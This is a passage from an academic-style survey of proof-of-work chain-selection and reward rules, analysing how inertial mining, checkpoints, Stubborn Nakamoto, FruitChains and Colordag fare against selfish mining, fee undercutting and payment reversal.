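How often this would happen depends on how fast blocks spread. Eyal and Sirer's 2013 figure of one fork in every 60 blocks corresponds to a delay of about ten seconds. If every fork took 36 blocks to settle, the chain would be forked more than a third of the time. Miners can now send blocks in a compact form that omits transactions the receiver already has, which shortens the delay. With a delay of one second, about one block in 600 would start a fork. That is about one fork every four days, and the chain would be forked about 6% of the time.

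*The Power of Random Symmetry-Breaking in Nakamoto Consensus* (Su, Liu and Narula, 2021) shows that random tie-breaking deals with frequent forks differently. In the paper's most extreme case, all n miners are honest and each finds a block in every round. Each miner then picks one of the n longest chains at random and extends it. No round produces just one new block that could bring the miners onto the same chain. Even so, the part at the end of their chains that they don't all share is, on average, at most proportional to n, however long the chains get.

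The proof traces any two chains backwards from their last blocks. The miners who found these blocks chose parent blocks independently, so they chose the same one with probability 1/n. If they chose different parents, the same holds for those parents one round earlier. The two chains therefore meet after n steps back on average, and they are identical before that point.

Under inertial mining, miners don't choose again once they have moved to a branch, so it loses the agreement that comes from choosing at random between tied branches. An even split ends only when one side happens to find enough extra blocks. But random choice allows the late ties that inertia prevents. When some miners are hostile, Su and colleagues also need a verifiable delay function to stop attackers from adding more than one block per round to a chain. A random coin shared by all miners would make agreement trivial, but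 they consider it difficult and often infeasible to provide.

### Splitting the miners on purpose

With instant delivery, a withheld block A1 that A publishes in reply to a rival block H1 has an even chance in the shared draw. With delay, arrival order can replace the draw. Miners who receive A1 first move on to it by direct continuation, those who receive H1 first move on to H1, and the rule then gives neither group a reason to return to the parent and draw.

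This is dangerous because A adds its own power to one side. If A has 30% of the power and the rest splits evenly, A's branch has 65%. Under the ordinary rule, that branch wins a tie 65% of the time. With I = 6, the race lasts much longer, so A's branch wins 98% of the time. The losing side also wastes every block it finds during the race.

The table shows how much a hidden block is worth to A, using the same points as before. A publishes both blocks if it finds a second one before the others find any. The last column is a new calculation that assumes no other delays or forks.

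| A's mining power | Publish at once | Withhold, shared draw, very large I | Withhold, others split evenly, I = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.47 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 2.21 |

Under the ordinary rule with the same even split, this plan is profitable only for a miner with more than a third of the power. With I = 6, it becomes profitable at about 6% of the power. A lead threshold without a working shared draw can therefore make withholding much more attractive than it is in Bitcoin.

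The attack depends on good connections. A's branch needs more than half of the total power, so a miner with 30% needs at least 29% of the others' power to join it. Qubic would probably have failed because its blocks usually arrived second.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues propose an exception for forks of length one, which they expect to be the usual result of short outages. Miners would settle these forks with a random choice instead of waiting for a lead of I. They propose this for efficiency, but if all miners use the same random choice, the exception also counters this attack and rescues an honest miner who is alone on its branch. They believe their proof would still apply, but they don't show that it does.

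The exception also lets A ignore H1 and mine a rival on the same parent, as under the Bitcoin Cash proposal. But the rival has an even chance of winning the draw, so it is worth half a point. For every minority miner, that is less than an honest block is worth, so the plan fails.

Delay leaves another way around the exception. Suppose A has two hidden blocks when H1 appears and publishes both. The fork now has two blocks on one side and one on the other, so it is not a one-block fork, and miners stay with whichever side they saw first. A can plan for this by hiding its first block. If the others find the next block, A enters the draw. If A finds a second block first, it uses the two-block split when H1 appears, unless it finds a third before then, in which case it publishes all three. By a rough calculation, this plan averages 1.23 points for a 30% miner that splits the others evenly, compared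 with 0.97 for publishing the same blocks as it finds them.

A better exception might depend on time rather than length. Miners could treat each new block as provisional for a few seconds, then hold the shared draw among all the rivals that had arrived. That would restore the simultaneous publication in the model. But A could split miners by releasing its blocks just before the deadline, as it can under Publish or Perish, and inertia would keep them split. Nobody has analysed inertial mining with such a window.

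### Joining in the middle of a fork

A miner who joins Bitcoin can compare the chains it receives and take the longest. The order of arrival matters only in a tie. Under inertial mining, the blocks alone don't determine the right branch. Suppose branch X has 100 blocks since the fork, branch Y has 103, and the lead threshold I is six. Y's lead is below the threshold, so miners on each branch should stay where they started. A newcomer started on neither branch, so it can't use this rule to choose between them.

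The game of Mueller-Frank and colleagues has a fixed set of miners who all watch from the first block, so the rule does not need to cover newcomers. Applied literally, it would start them at the genesis block. With no chain six blocks ahead, they would choose at random between the children at every fork on the way up, and could end on a one-block orphan that everyone else had abandoned years before. Ignoring branches at least I blocks behind the longest would fix that, but newcomers would still have to toss a coin between X and Y, even if every other honest miner was on X.

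Honest miners could ask other computers which branch they are extending, but an attacker can run thousands of computers and answer for all of them. Watching which branch gets new blocks is safer, since finding blocks takes work. If 70% of the mining power is on branch X, there is a 92% chance that X gets most of the next eleven blocks. Waiting for eleven blocks takes nearly two hours, and it doesn't help if the honest miners are evenly divided.

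An attacker who controls a newcomer's first connections has an easier method, which is to show the newcomer only Y. The newcomer then starts at the end of Y, as the rule prescribes. When X arrives later, inertia keeps the newcomer on Y unless X is six blocks longer. Under Bitcoin's rule, the newcomer would switch to X as soon as it became the longer chain. The same applies to a miner who restarts its computer and loses the record of where it was working.

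Once honest miners are divided, the attacker can prolong the fork without hiding anything. It adds each of its blocks to whichever branch is behind and publishes immediately. If the honest miners are split evenly, the fork then lasts:

| Attacker's mining power | I = 6 | I = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 blocks (6 hours) | 100 blocks (17 hours) |
| 10% | 56 blocks (9 hours) | 219 blocks (36 hours) |
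| 30% | 182 blocks (30 hours) | 2,429 blocks (17 days) |

A larger threshold makes this attack much stronger, because the attacker has more time to erase each lead that one branch gains over the other. The attacker's blocks are spread over both branches, so it gains no obvious advantage in its share of the chain, but nearly half of all blocks become orphans and payments remain uncertain. A threshold chosen only to stop profitable withholding could therefore help someone who wants to disrupt the currency.

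### Withholding that looks like delay

An attacker can hide among accidental forks. This could matter to a miner who fears that open selfish mining would reduce the currency's price.

Call a height contested if both A and another miner have a block there. In Bahrani and Weinberg's simplified delay model, each height is contested independently with the same probability when all miners are honest. Ordinary selfish mining produces contested heights in clusters, because a miner who has just used one hidden block often has more.

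Bahrani and Weinberg construct a strategy that breaks up the clusters. A chooses a target conflict rate β slightly above the natural rate. Whenever A finds a block it doesn't immediately need to win an existing conflict, it randomly either uses the block to start a new conflict or publishes it in time to avoid one. A calculates the odds from what it knows about its hidden lead, so that every height is contested with probability β regardless of what happened before. A gives up some profitable conflicts, but the resulting block tree has exactly the same statistics as one built by honest miners with slightly more delay.

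If A wins a fraction δ of contested heights, its share of the chain is

α − (1 − α − δ)β.

The strategy is profitable exactly when δ exceeds 1 − α. Bahrani and Weinberg prove that, for any natural fork rate, a miner that loses every tie profits from it if the miner has at least 38.2% of the mining power. A miner of any size profits if it wins every tie.

The gain can't exceed αβ, so it shrinks as the network improves. If one height in 60 is contested, a 40% miner gains at most two thirds of a percentage point. The disguise hides the attack only in the shape of the tree, so someone who records when blocks arrive might notice that A's blocks tend to appear just after rival blocks.

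A large lead threshold with a working shared draw should remove the profit. A would then win at most about half of contested heights, but it must win more than 1 − α of them to profit, and 1 − α is more than half for every minority miner. However, miners cannot tell from the tree alone whether the draw is working, and an attacker who splits them by arrival order could make its early attempts look like ordinary delay.

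### Deployed limits on reorganisation

Several currencies have adopted rules that resist switching branches to guard against attackers who might rewrite old payments, not to make honest mining an equilibrium.

Bitcoin Cash introduced two such rules in November 2018, days after a disputed upgrade. Bitcoin ABC (2018), which then produced the currency's main software, wrote that a few miners were still threatening to reorganise the chain. The first rule, according to the release notes for version 0.18.5, is a rolling checkpoint. By default, a computer finalises a block at a depth of ten and refuses every branch that conflicts with it. The second rule, parking, penalises rival branches according to the depth of the fork, to hinder medium-sized reorganisations.

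Parking resembles a lead threshold in that it asks more of a rival branch than being longer. A rolling checkpoint goes further, since no lead is ever enough. If an attacker releases a long secret branch just as some computers are finalising the tenth block, computers on either side can finalise conflicting blocks, and no amount of later mining will reunite them. With inertial mining, a lead of I eventually would. (Publish or Perish with k = 3 also recovers, though possibly after more than 20 blocks.)

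CoinGeek (2018), an outlet hostile to Bitcoin ABC, republished an objection that Bitcoin ABC's software would now reject a branch with more proof of work, and that there was no evidence of the attacks this was meant to stop. Bitcoin ABC had spoken only of threats, but a defence against deep reorganisation has to be in place before an attack. The software has since moved to a separate currency, eCash, and adopted a voting system called Avalanche. Bitcoin ABC removed the ten-block checkpoint in version 0.26.12, when it affected only computers with Avalanche switched off.

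After several successful attacks, Ethereum Classic adopted MESS (Modified Exponential Subjective Scoring) in 2020. Under this rule, the longer ago a rival branch split from the current one, the more work it needs relative to the current one to replace it. Recent accidental forks therefore settle almost as usual, while an old secret branch faces a heavy penalty. The rule is "subjective" because computers that were already online can prefer a different branch from a computer that has just joined. Inertial mining has the same problem.

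### Stopping instead of switching

Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, design Stubborn Nakamoto, a protocol that never reverses a finalised block, however much computing power an attacker has. Like Zhang, they trace Bitcoin's weakness to its tolerance for network splits, since an attacker with a secret branch in effect pretends to have been cut off from the network.

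In Stubborn Nakamoto, miners still extend the longest chain, but they finalise blocks in steps. Let Δ be the longest time a message can take to travel between honest participants.

1. A participant certifies a block once it is k deep in the longest chain it has seen.
2. It waits for 2Δ. If it has by then seen evidence that somebody else could have certified a conflicting block, it halts. Otherwise it finalises its own block.
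3. It checks again 4Δ after certification and halts if it finds such evidence.

Two honest participants can't finalise conflicting blocks. Each waits 2Δ after certifying a chain before finalising, and each hears of the other's chain within Δ after the other certifies it. For both to finalise without noticing the conflict, each would have to finish waiting before hearing of the other's chain. Each would then have to certify more than Δ earlier than the other, which is impossible.

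The drawback is that an attacker with enough power can stop the system. Leshno and colleagues prove that restarting it requires outside help. For example, the community could agree on a new genesis block that extends the blocks one honest participant has already certified. The attacker can halt the system again, but it has to build a new conflicting chain each time, and the restart discards that chain's blocks.

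Newcomers follow a separate procedure. They wait until no new block has arrived for 6Δ, and halt if they see two conflicting blocks that are each k deep in chains tied for longest. This is safe against an attacker of unlimited power only if at least one honest participant has stayed online without halting. Leshno and colleagues also consider a version in which established participants ignore a late attacking branch and carry on. Newcomers then lose the guarantee because they cannot tell which branch was late, so they need outside help to find the right one.

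Neither version remedies selfish mining, which Leshno and colleagues leave outside their scope. Until a block is k deep, miners still switch to any longer chain, so A can displace a rival's single block by publishing two secret ones, as it can in Bitcoin.

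## Would self-interested miners adopt the rule and keep to it?

In a Nash equilibrium, no miner gains by deviating alone while everyone else follows the rule. Miners might still abandon the rule once a fork has appeared, settle on a worse equilibrium, or deviate in groups. They may also care about more than their long-run share of blocks, which is the only payoff that Mueller-Frank and colleagues count. Real miners collect fees, pay for electricity and make payments that they might like to reverse.

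### Staying on a shorter branch

Inertial mining sometimes requires miners to extend a branch that is up to I − 1 blocks shorter than its rival. Only blocks on the longest chain earn rewards, so a selfish miner might be expected to switch to the rival. Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove only that inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium, not that it is subgame perfect. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium from every situation onward, including situations that only a deviation can bring about. When blocks can be secret, miners don't know exactly which situation they are in, so a full treatment also has to specify what they believe.

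Staying is usually the best reply because everybody else stays. Suppose I is 6, all the other miners are on branch X, and branch Y is three blocks longer. A miner with 5% of the power who moves to Y works there alone. The others will follow only if Y gains three more blocks on X, which has about a 0.015% chance of happening.

Miners may have reason to abandon even the ordinary longest-chain rule. In *Getting Blockchain Incentives Right*, Ebrahimi, Routledge and Zetlin-Jones (2019) study a game in which miners choose where to build but cannot hide blocks. The rule is a Nash equilibrium in this game if no transaction takes money from a miner. But it can fail after a fork, because a miner with large balances on a slightly shorter branch may prefer to extend that one. In a tie, they argue, each miner will choose the branch on which it owns most.

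A shared coin toss is hard to enforce under the ordinary rule because a miner that loses the toss can still win by finding the next block on its own branch. Under inertial mining with I = 6, a miner with 10% of the mining power that ignores the toss has to get six blocks ahead alone. Its chance of doing so is about one in 530,000, so it does better to accept the result.

The rule can still fail after a deviation, because where miners should work depends on where they were working before. Suppose A has 40% of the power and B and C have 30% each. C hides a block, publishes it when B finds a rival block, and loses the draw, but keeps working on its own block. When C goes back to following the rule, its current block is its own, so under the rule it stays there until the other branch is I blocks longer.

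B and C are now on different branches, and A can start a third, which grows faster than either of theirs. A publishes enough blocks to keep its branch the longest but never lets the public lead reach I, so B and C never switch. In the long run, A owns the whole chain. With I = 10, the plan fails at most 15% of the time, and a larger I makes failure less likely. Following the rule is not A's best reply here, so inertial mining, taken literally, is not subgame perfect.

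A small change would fix this. Miners could always mine where a miner who had never broken the rule would now be mining. Anyone who has watched the network from the start can calculate this from the public blocks and random values, so C would rejoin the others at once. Miners who joined late cannot calculate it.

All of a miner's opponents would then work on the same block after any history, and the theorem rules out a profitable continuation. Suppose some fork let a miner expect a long-run share above α from then on. The miner could try to bring about that fork from the start, and mine honestly forever if the attempt failed. Failure would not lower the miner's long-run share, because no finite stretch of blocks affects it. The plan would therefore have an expected share above α, which contradicts the theorem.

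This argument is not in the paper, and it depends on miners having unlimited patience. That assumption also makes their incentive to follow the rule very weak, because a miner could spend a year on the wrong branch without reducing its long-run share.

### Other equilibria

The mining game has other equilibria, some of them very bad. In one that Mueller-Frank and colleagues describe, every miner builds only on its own blocks and publishes each one immediately. If one miner is larger than each of the others, it ends up with the entire longest chain, even without a majority.

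Suppose five miners have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the mining power, and each extends only its own chain. After 1,000 blocks their chains have about 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 blocks, and only the longest earns rewards. The miner with 25% cannot improve its position by adding blocks to the end of the leader's chain, because nobody else builds on them and the leader's own chain soon overtakes them. The miner can move to the new end and try again, but its share of the chain shrinks toward zero as the chain grows.

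Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider this outcome unrealistic, because the other miners would have no reason to keep mining and the currency would probably collapse. The outcome still shows that an equilibrium can be self-enforcing without being fair or useful.

If one miner has more than half of the mining power, it ends up with the whole chain in every equilibrium. It can always do this by extending only its own blocks, so it would deviate from any arrangement that gave it less. Neither this result nor the theorem about inertial mining covers a miner with exactly half.

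Miners also have to agree on which branch's coins have value. In *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019), miners publish every block at once, and a coin's value depends on how many miners are active on its branch when its owner sells. Following the longest chain is an equilibrium in this model. Abandoning the last several blocks whenever some agreed random signal appears is also an equilibrium, because a miner who expects everyone else to leave would earn nothing by staying.

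A fork can last indefinitely. Miners who have earned a lot on the old branch want to protect those coins, while those who have earned little there gain more by joining the majority on a new one. In one example with five miners, three move to the new branch and two stay. A coin is then worth 60% of its pre-fork value on the new branch and 40% on the old one, and each new block gives the miner who earned it another reason to stay on that branch.

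Bitcoin's fork of March 2013 shows how much miners' expectations of each other matter. A bug made the older version of the software reject a block that the newer version accepted. The newer version's branch was longer and had most of the mining power, but developers wanted miners to return to the older version's branch. BTC Guild, one of the largest pools, switched back, and the others followed. The fork lasted about eight hours and orphaned more than 24 blocks, and Bitcoin's price fell by 25% during that time. Miners deliberately moved to a shorter branch, which neither the ordinary longest-chain rule nor a lead threshold prescribes.

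### When only some miners use the threshold

Kroll, Davey and Felten, in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, distinguish agreement about the rules from agreement about the state of the game. A lead threshold needs both. Miners have to agree on I and on the source of the random draw before a fork starts, or they will mine on different branches when it does.

Miners lose almost nothing by adopting the rule while the chain has no forks, since they then behave exactly as they do in Bitcoin. Adopters are worse off when others switch to a longer branch and they stay on the shorter one.

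Suppose A has 30% of the mining power and publishes two secret blocks against one public block. Miners who follow the ordinary rule move to A's branch. Adopters use the shared draw, which keeps them on the public block half of the time. If their branch becomes longer, the ordinary miners switch to it. The table shows how often A's branch wins if I is 6 and A gives up once it falls behind.

| Share of the other miners' power that uses the threshold | A's branch wins |
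|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 51% |

The first adopters therefore protect almost nobody. With 20% adoption, the adopters who stay with the public block compete against 86% of the total power. They stay on their branch for about seven more blocks and lose roughly one block between them, while a miner under the old rule would have lost nothing by switching. The adopters' branch grows faster than A's only if more than 71% of the other miners' power uses the threshold. If A has 40% of the power, the required share rises to 83%.

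So a miner prefers to use whichever rule most others use. Biais and colleagues find the same pattern for software upgrades, where it is an equilibrium for everyone to keep the old version and also for everyone to adopt the new one, even if every miner would prefer the other outcome. The upgrades they study make the two versions incompatible, but a lead threshold leaves both branches valid, so a split over the threshold would normally end once one branch was far enough ahead.

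Getting past the early stage would take a coordinated switch, for example at an agreed block height. Miners could announce their support beforehand, but doing so takes no effort, and nobody can check the announcements on a chain without forks.

Accidental forks would rarely show whether miners wait for a lead of I. Biais and colleagues collected 935 forks that one Bitcoin node recorded between March 2014 and December 2017, and 928 of them were one block long. If miners settled one-block forks at random, as Mueller-Frank and colleagues suggest, only the other seven would have shown whether they waited.

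Pools have neglected duties of this kind before. In July 2015, pools with about 40% of Bitcoin's mining power were building on new blocks without fully checking them, which saved time. Other miners could not see this until somebody produced an invalid block and the pools extended it into a six-block fork. A second, three-block fork followed the next day.

### Pools acting together

A pool counts as one miner in the theorem if its operator decides which block its members mine on. In May 2018, according to Biais and colleagues, ten pools had about 86% of Bitcoin's mining power. AntPool, BTC.com and Slush Pool each had more than 10%.

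This concentration makes a new rule easier to introduce, because a handful of operators could agree on it in one conversation. It also makes joint deviations easier. Six average-sized pools among those ten would together have had a majority, and no chain-selection rule keeps the chain fair against a majority.

Smaller coalitions also affect the choice of I. The existing proof requires I = 8 if the largest pool has 20% of the power, but I = 238 if two such pools act together with 40%. The true minimum is probably much lower in both cases. Miners would still have to choose I for the largest group that could plausibly cooperate, and they cannot tell from the blocks who is cooperating.

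Members can leave a pool that misbehaves, which gives its operator some reason to follow the rules. But they have to notice the misbehavior first, and an operator who shares the extra income from it gives them a reason to stay.

### When some blocks are worth more than others

A miner's share of blocks is a good measure of its income only while most of that income comes from newly issued coins. As the number of new coins keeps halving, transaction fees will become the main source of income. *Inertial Mining*, the first version of Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz's paper, puts fees at 1% to 10% of miners' revenue and leaves them out of the model.

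Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016), in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, analysed what happens when fees are miners' only income. Suppose the last block took 100 bitcoins in fees and only 5 are waiting for the next one. A miner can extend the chain and collect 5, or build a rival to the last block, take 55 and leave 50 for whoever builds on it. In a tie, a selfish miner prefers the branch with more unclaimed fees, so the rival may well win. Carlsten and colleagues call this undercutting, and in some of their simulations miners did it more and more aggressively.

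A lead threshold blocks this attack if the other miners follow the rule. They are already mining on the rich block when the rival appears, and they will not switch unless the rival's branch gets I blocks ahead. A single miner also has little reason to switch for the fees, because it would be mining on the rival branch alone.

However, the suggested exception for one-block forks would allow undercutting again. Bahrani and colleagues report that on 22 August 2024, a rush to use a new service called Babylon raised the fees in one Bitcoin block to 9.5 bitcoins, from 0.14 in the block before. Each block also paid 3.125 new bitcoins. If the next block had offered only the usual 0.14, a small miner could have earned about 3.3 bitcoins by extending the chain. A rival block containing all the same transactions would have been worth about 12.8, or 6.4 on average with an even chance of winning the draw.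 The high fees actually lasted for seven blocks, so the temptation to undercut would have come at the end of that run.

Withholding is a harder problem, because a lead threshold does not remove it, however large I is. A block found seconds after the previous one contains almost no fees, so a miner risks little by hiding it. Let f be the fraction of miners' average income that comes from fees, and measure income in units of the average income from a block. Assume that fees arrive steadily and that each block collects all waiting fees.

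Suppose A has just found a nearly empty block. Publishing it earns (1 − f)(1 − α) points, by the same accounting as before. If A hides it and also finds the next block, A publishes both and nothing changes. If somebody else finds the next block, A publishes its own and has an even chance in the draw. Winning is worth 1 − f in new coins, counting the destroyed block. It also returns the destroyed block's fees to the waiting pool, where A collects them with probability α. Hiding therefore pays when

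½[(1 − f) + αf] > (1 − f)(1 − α),

which simplifies to

α > (1 − f)/(2 − f).

| Fees as a share of income | Hiding an almost empty block pays above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

This affects only miners very close to half of the mining power when fees are 10% of income or less, but it affects every miner when fees are the only income. A miner with 10% of the power then earns more by hiding any block it finds within about a minute of the previous one. The gain is small, roughly 0.2% of income for that miner and 1.4% for a miner with 30%, but it means inertial mining is no longer an exact equilibrium for any lead. The table comes from a new calculation for one simple plan, so better plans could lower the figures further.

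Carlsten and colleagues had already found a similar strategy under the ordinary rule. It is profitable for a miner of any size, however badly connected, even before the difficulty falls. Bahrani and colleagues model rewards that combine new coins, steady fees and occasional large windfalls. For a miner who loses every tie, the threshold for hiding only low-value blocks is about 22% lower than with new coins alone. A miner who concentrates on the windfalls can profit with less than 10% of the power.

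Some miners may already be responding to fees. Thürkauf, in *Unruly by Design*, summarises a study with Fabian Schär and David Yermack that uses records of waiting transactions from 2017 to 2025. Competing blocks at the same height were more common when the last block had collected much more in fees than were available to the next one. The next block was also less likely to appear within the first few seconds, as expected if some miners were trying to replace the last block. The effect is small, and the evidence is indirect, since nobody observed miners choosing which block to build on.

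### Electricity costs

The basic mining game assumes that machines always run at full capacity, but miners who pay for electricity may prefer to switch some of them off. In *Energy Equilibria in Proof-of-Work Mining*, Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2019) consider two identical miners who choose how much of their capacity to use in each of two successive difficulty periods. If electricity at full power costs more than half of their revenue, both run below capacity in the first period so that the puzzles will be easier in the second. If it costs 90% of revenue, each uses about 52% of its capacity in the first period.

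Leaving machines switched off creates no fork, so a chain-selection rule cannot discourage it. Idle machines can still weaken the rule, because α is a share of running machines. If honest miners switch off half their machines, an attacker with 30% of all machines has 46% of the active power, and a lead chosen for 30% may be too short.

Fees add to the problem. Carlsten and colleagues point out that if miners earned only fees and no new coins, they would have nothing to gain from mining just after a block had collected all the waiting fees. They would save money by pausing until enough new fees had arrived, and the network would be easier to attack in the meantime.

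### Payments worth reversing

A miner may also deviate to take back a payment. Suppose a seller hands over goods once the payment is six blocks deep, and a buyer with 30% of the mining power then starts a rival branch from just before the payment. Under the ordinary rule, the buyer has to gain seven blocks on the other miners, and has a 0.27% chance of succeeding if they never give up. With I = 6, the buyer has to gain twelve blocks, which cuts the chance to 0.004%.

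A lead threshold therefore makes such attacks much harder, but an attempt can still be worthwhile if the payment is large enough. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes miners gain nothing from reversing a payment.

*Achieving Consensus on Blockchains* (Ebrahimi, Guennewig and colleagues, 2025) models miners who care about their balances on each branch. A balance is worth more if more of the other miners' power is on that branch. In one example under the longest-chain rule, where sellers deliver after one further block, a very patient miner with 30% of the mining power profits from an attack if the payment exceeds about 14 block rewards, or 45 bitcoins.

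Their remedy is a checkpoint that moves forward with the chain, normally one block behind its end. Miners ignore every branch that splits off before the checkpoint, and sellers wait until the checkpoint has reached a payment. Reversing a payment is then never worthwhile, however large the payment or the attacker's mining power. But delays can leave miners permanently divided, as with Bitcoin Cash's rolling checkpoint.

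Miners might still disagree about the blocks after the checkpoint, so Ebrahimi and colleagues propose following the branch whose supporters have the most mining power. A branch's supporters are all the miners who stand to gain from it. A large miner with coins on a shorter branch then has no reason to rebel, because either its power has already made that branch the winner or one more block will not change the result.

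This rule is provably an equilibrium after every public history, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium. But the proof uses a model in which miners cannot withhold blocks, so it does not cover selfish mining.

The voting rule also requires blocks to contain no transactions while a fork is open. Otherwise, a miner could include a small payment to a large rival to win its vote for the branch. Users would have to wait until the fork was over for their transactions to be included. Miners would also need to know who owned the coins on each branch and how much mining power each owner had, but Bitcoin's miners can hide both by using new keys.

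## How do rules that change the rewards compare?

Chain-selection rules determine which blocks end up on the longest chain, and the ordinary reward rule pays only the miners of those blocks. Another family of proposals leaves chain selection mostly unchanged and pays for some of the work that would otherwise go unpaid. If a miner still gets paid for a displaced block, A gains little by displacing it.

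Paying for orphaned blocks also reduces what a miner loses when an attack fails. The simplest rule would pay every published block in full, so that no miner could gain by withholding. But Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Colordag* that miners would then have no reason to build a chain, because they would earn just as much by attaching every block to the genesis block. While Ethereum used proof of work, it paid a fixed part of the reward for some orphans. Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting*, cite a study by Ritz and Zugenmaier in which these payments lowered the profit threshold for selfish mining.

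### What a contested height is worth

Suppose A has 30% of the mining power, and one of its blocks competes with another miner's block at the same height. The table shows A's score under the fee method, with a fee of 0.3 for every unit of reward that anyone receives.

| Treatment of the two blocks | A receives | Others receive | A's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contest, both blocks join the chain | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
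| Ordinary rule, A wins | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary rule, A loses | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Equal split of one reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Split in proportion to power | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Neither block earns anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, A gets 1 − 2α points without a contest and half as many under an equal split. A does no better than zero if the reward is split proportionally or nobody is paid. All three rules therefore make a contest unprofitable for any minority miner, as long as A can't prevent the others' block from being counted. Much of the difference between the designs below comes from how well they meet that condition.

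### FruitChains

In FruitChains, which Pass and Shi proposed in 2017, miners look for both blocks and smaller proofs of work called fruits. The first part of each hash determines whether the miner has found a fruit, and the last part whether it has found a block (Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues, 2026, *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios*). Fruits hold the transactions and earn the rewards, while blocks record the fruits. Each fruit names a recent block and earns a reward only if a later block on the longest chain records it within a set number of blocks, after which the fruit is stale.

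If A displaces an honest block that recorded ten fruits, the next honest block can record them again, so the miners of those fruits lose nothing. To destroy a fruit, A has to keep every honest block off the chain until the fruit is stale. A minority miner can rarely do this if the window is long, because its long-run share of the blocks cannot exceed α/(1 − α).

Over a long enough period, each miner's share of the fruits therefore stays close to its share of the power. If the relative error is at most δ, A earns at most (1 + δ)α by deviating and at least (1 − δ)α by mining honestly. Deviating then multiplies its income by at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 + 3δ for δ below 0.3. So honest mining is an approximate equilibrium if every miner has less than half of the power.

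Kiayias and Stouka (2020) prove a stronger version in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*. The original result assumes that total rewards are fixed, but theirs allows the total to depend on how long the system runs. If all miners are equally powerful, a coalition of fewer than half of them still gains almost nothing by deviating, with overwhelming probability. This holds even if the other miners disagree about who has earned what. The proof assumes fixed puzzle difficulty.

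The guarantee applies only over a long window of blocks, which the original proof sets at 17κ, where κ is a security parameter. Even if κ were only 20, Bitcoin miners would have to wait 340 blocks, or more than two days, before they could be sure of their income.

The advantage disappears when the window is short. Aumayr and colleagues compared several designs with a window of six blocks, using Zhang and Preneel's software for finding A's best strategy. FruitChains was the only design in which a miner with less than 25% of the power could gain by deviating. A miner with 38% got more than half of all rewards, as in Bitcoin. A's own fruits also survive its failed attacks, so it risks little by trying, and six blocks are few enough that it sometimes succeeds.

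### A deviation without risk

Abraham and colleagues object that, even with a long window, a FruitChains miner can gain by publishing all its blocks on time but recording only its own fruits in them. The miner loses nothing by doing this, and there is a small chance that an ignored fruit becomes stale, which raises the miner's share.

The chance of keeping the fruit out is tiny, because other miners' blocks will normally record it. With a window of six blocks, a miner with 30% of the power has to find all six, which happens 0.07% of the time. With 340 blocks, the chance is negligible. The gain is well within the ε allowed by an approximate equilibrium, but a miner who wants as much as possible has no reason to refuse it.

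If everyone did the same, the system would fail. A miner with 0.1% of the mining power has a 29% chance of finding a block within 340 blocks, so about 71% of its fruits would become stale. The transactions in the stale fruits would have to wait for another fruit.

Abraham and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, the ε-sure equilibrium. For each miner, there must be a set of histories, with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, in which honest mining is a best reply. The mining lottery and network delays alone determine which histories belong to this set, so the miner's strategy cannot affect its probability.

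Every ε-sure equilibrium of the mining game is also an ε-equilibrium, because a miner's share can rise by at most one in the remaining histories. The converse is false. If a player gets nothing for choosing 0 and ε for choosing 1, then choosing 0 is an ε-equilibrium, even though choosing 1 would be better in every history.

### Colordag

Colordag meets this standard if every miner has less than half of the power. It works as follows:

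1. A miner names as parents all the latest blocks it knows, meaning those that no other block has named yet, and publishes its own block at once.
2. The block's hash gives it one of several colours at random. The miner learns the colour only after finding the block.
3. Miners calculate the rewards for each colour separately, using only the blocks of that colour and the order between them.
4. A block is unacceptable if it lies too far off the longest path of its colour. It then earns nothing and has no effect on other rewards.
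5. If two acceptable blocks of one colour have the same height among the blocks of that colour, neither earns anything. All other acceptable blocks earn one unit.

Step 5 makes both sides of a fork lose equal rewards, so the smaller side loses a larger fraction of its total. Suppose A has 40 blocks and the others have 60. If A uses ten of its blocks to contest ten of theirs, it keeps 30 of the 80 remaining rewards, and its share falls from 40% to 37.5%. Step 4 stops A from cancelling old rewards by adding rivals to blocks found long ago.

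The colours deal with accidental forks. Without them, two honest miners who found blocks within seconds of each other would cancel each other's rewards, and their two blocks would lengthen the path by only one. With ten colours, this happens only when both blocks have the same colour, which is true of one such pair in ten.

The proof identifies a set of "safe" histories in which accidental forks are rare and no miner finds close to half of the blocks in any long stretch of one colour. The honest blocks then form a majority on a single path, so A cannot make them unacceptable. It can only sacrifice its own blocks to cancel honest ones. This holds even if A knows in advance who will win every lottery and how long every message will take.

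A guarantee this strong needs very long stretches. For a miner with 49% of the power, Abraham and colleagues give an example with stretches of 10,000 blocks of one colour, and wrongly put the chance of an unsafe history at one in ten million. Over 10,000 blocks, the standard deviation of a miner's share is half a percentage point, so a 49% miner exceeds their limit of 49.5% in about one stretch out of six. With their other settings unchanged, the condition in their proof requires about 5.7 million blocks of each colour, which would take Bitcoin more than a century even with a single colour. For a miner with 40%, it requires about 57,000.

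The theorem still holds, since it establishes only that suitable settings exist. Abraham and colleagues also expect much smaller values to work against a miner who cannot see the future, but their only evidence is from preliminary experiments.

### Splitting the reward

Rules that split rewards are designed for shorter delays. Under equal splitting, which Zhang and Preneel studied as "reward splitting", miners record competing blocks, and each height's reward is divided equally among the blocks at that height. A competing block counts only if it is recorded within a set number of blocks. A miner who finds enough blocks in a row to keep the rival block out can therefore still take the whole reward, so the threshold stays below one half.

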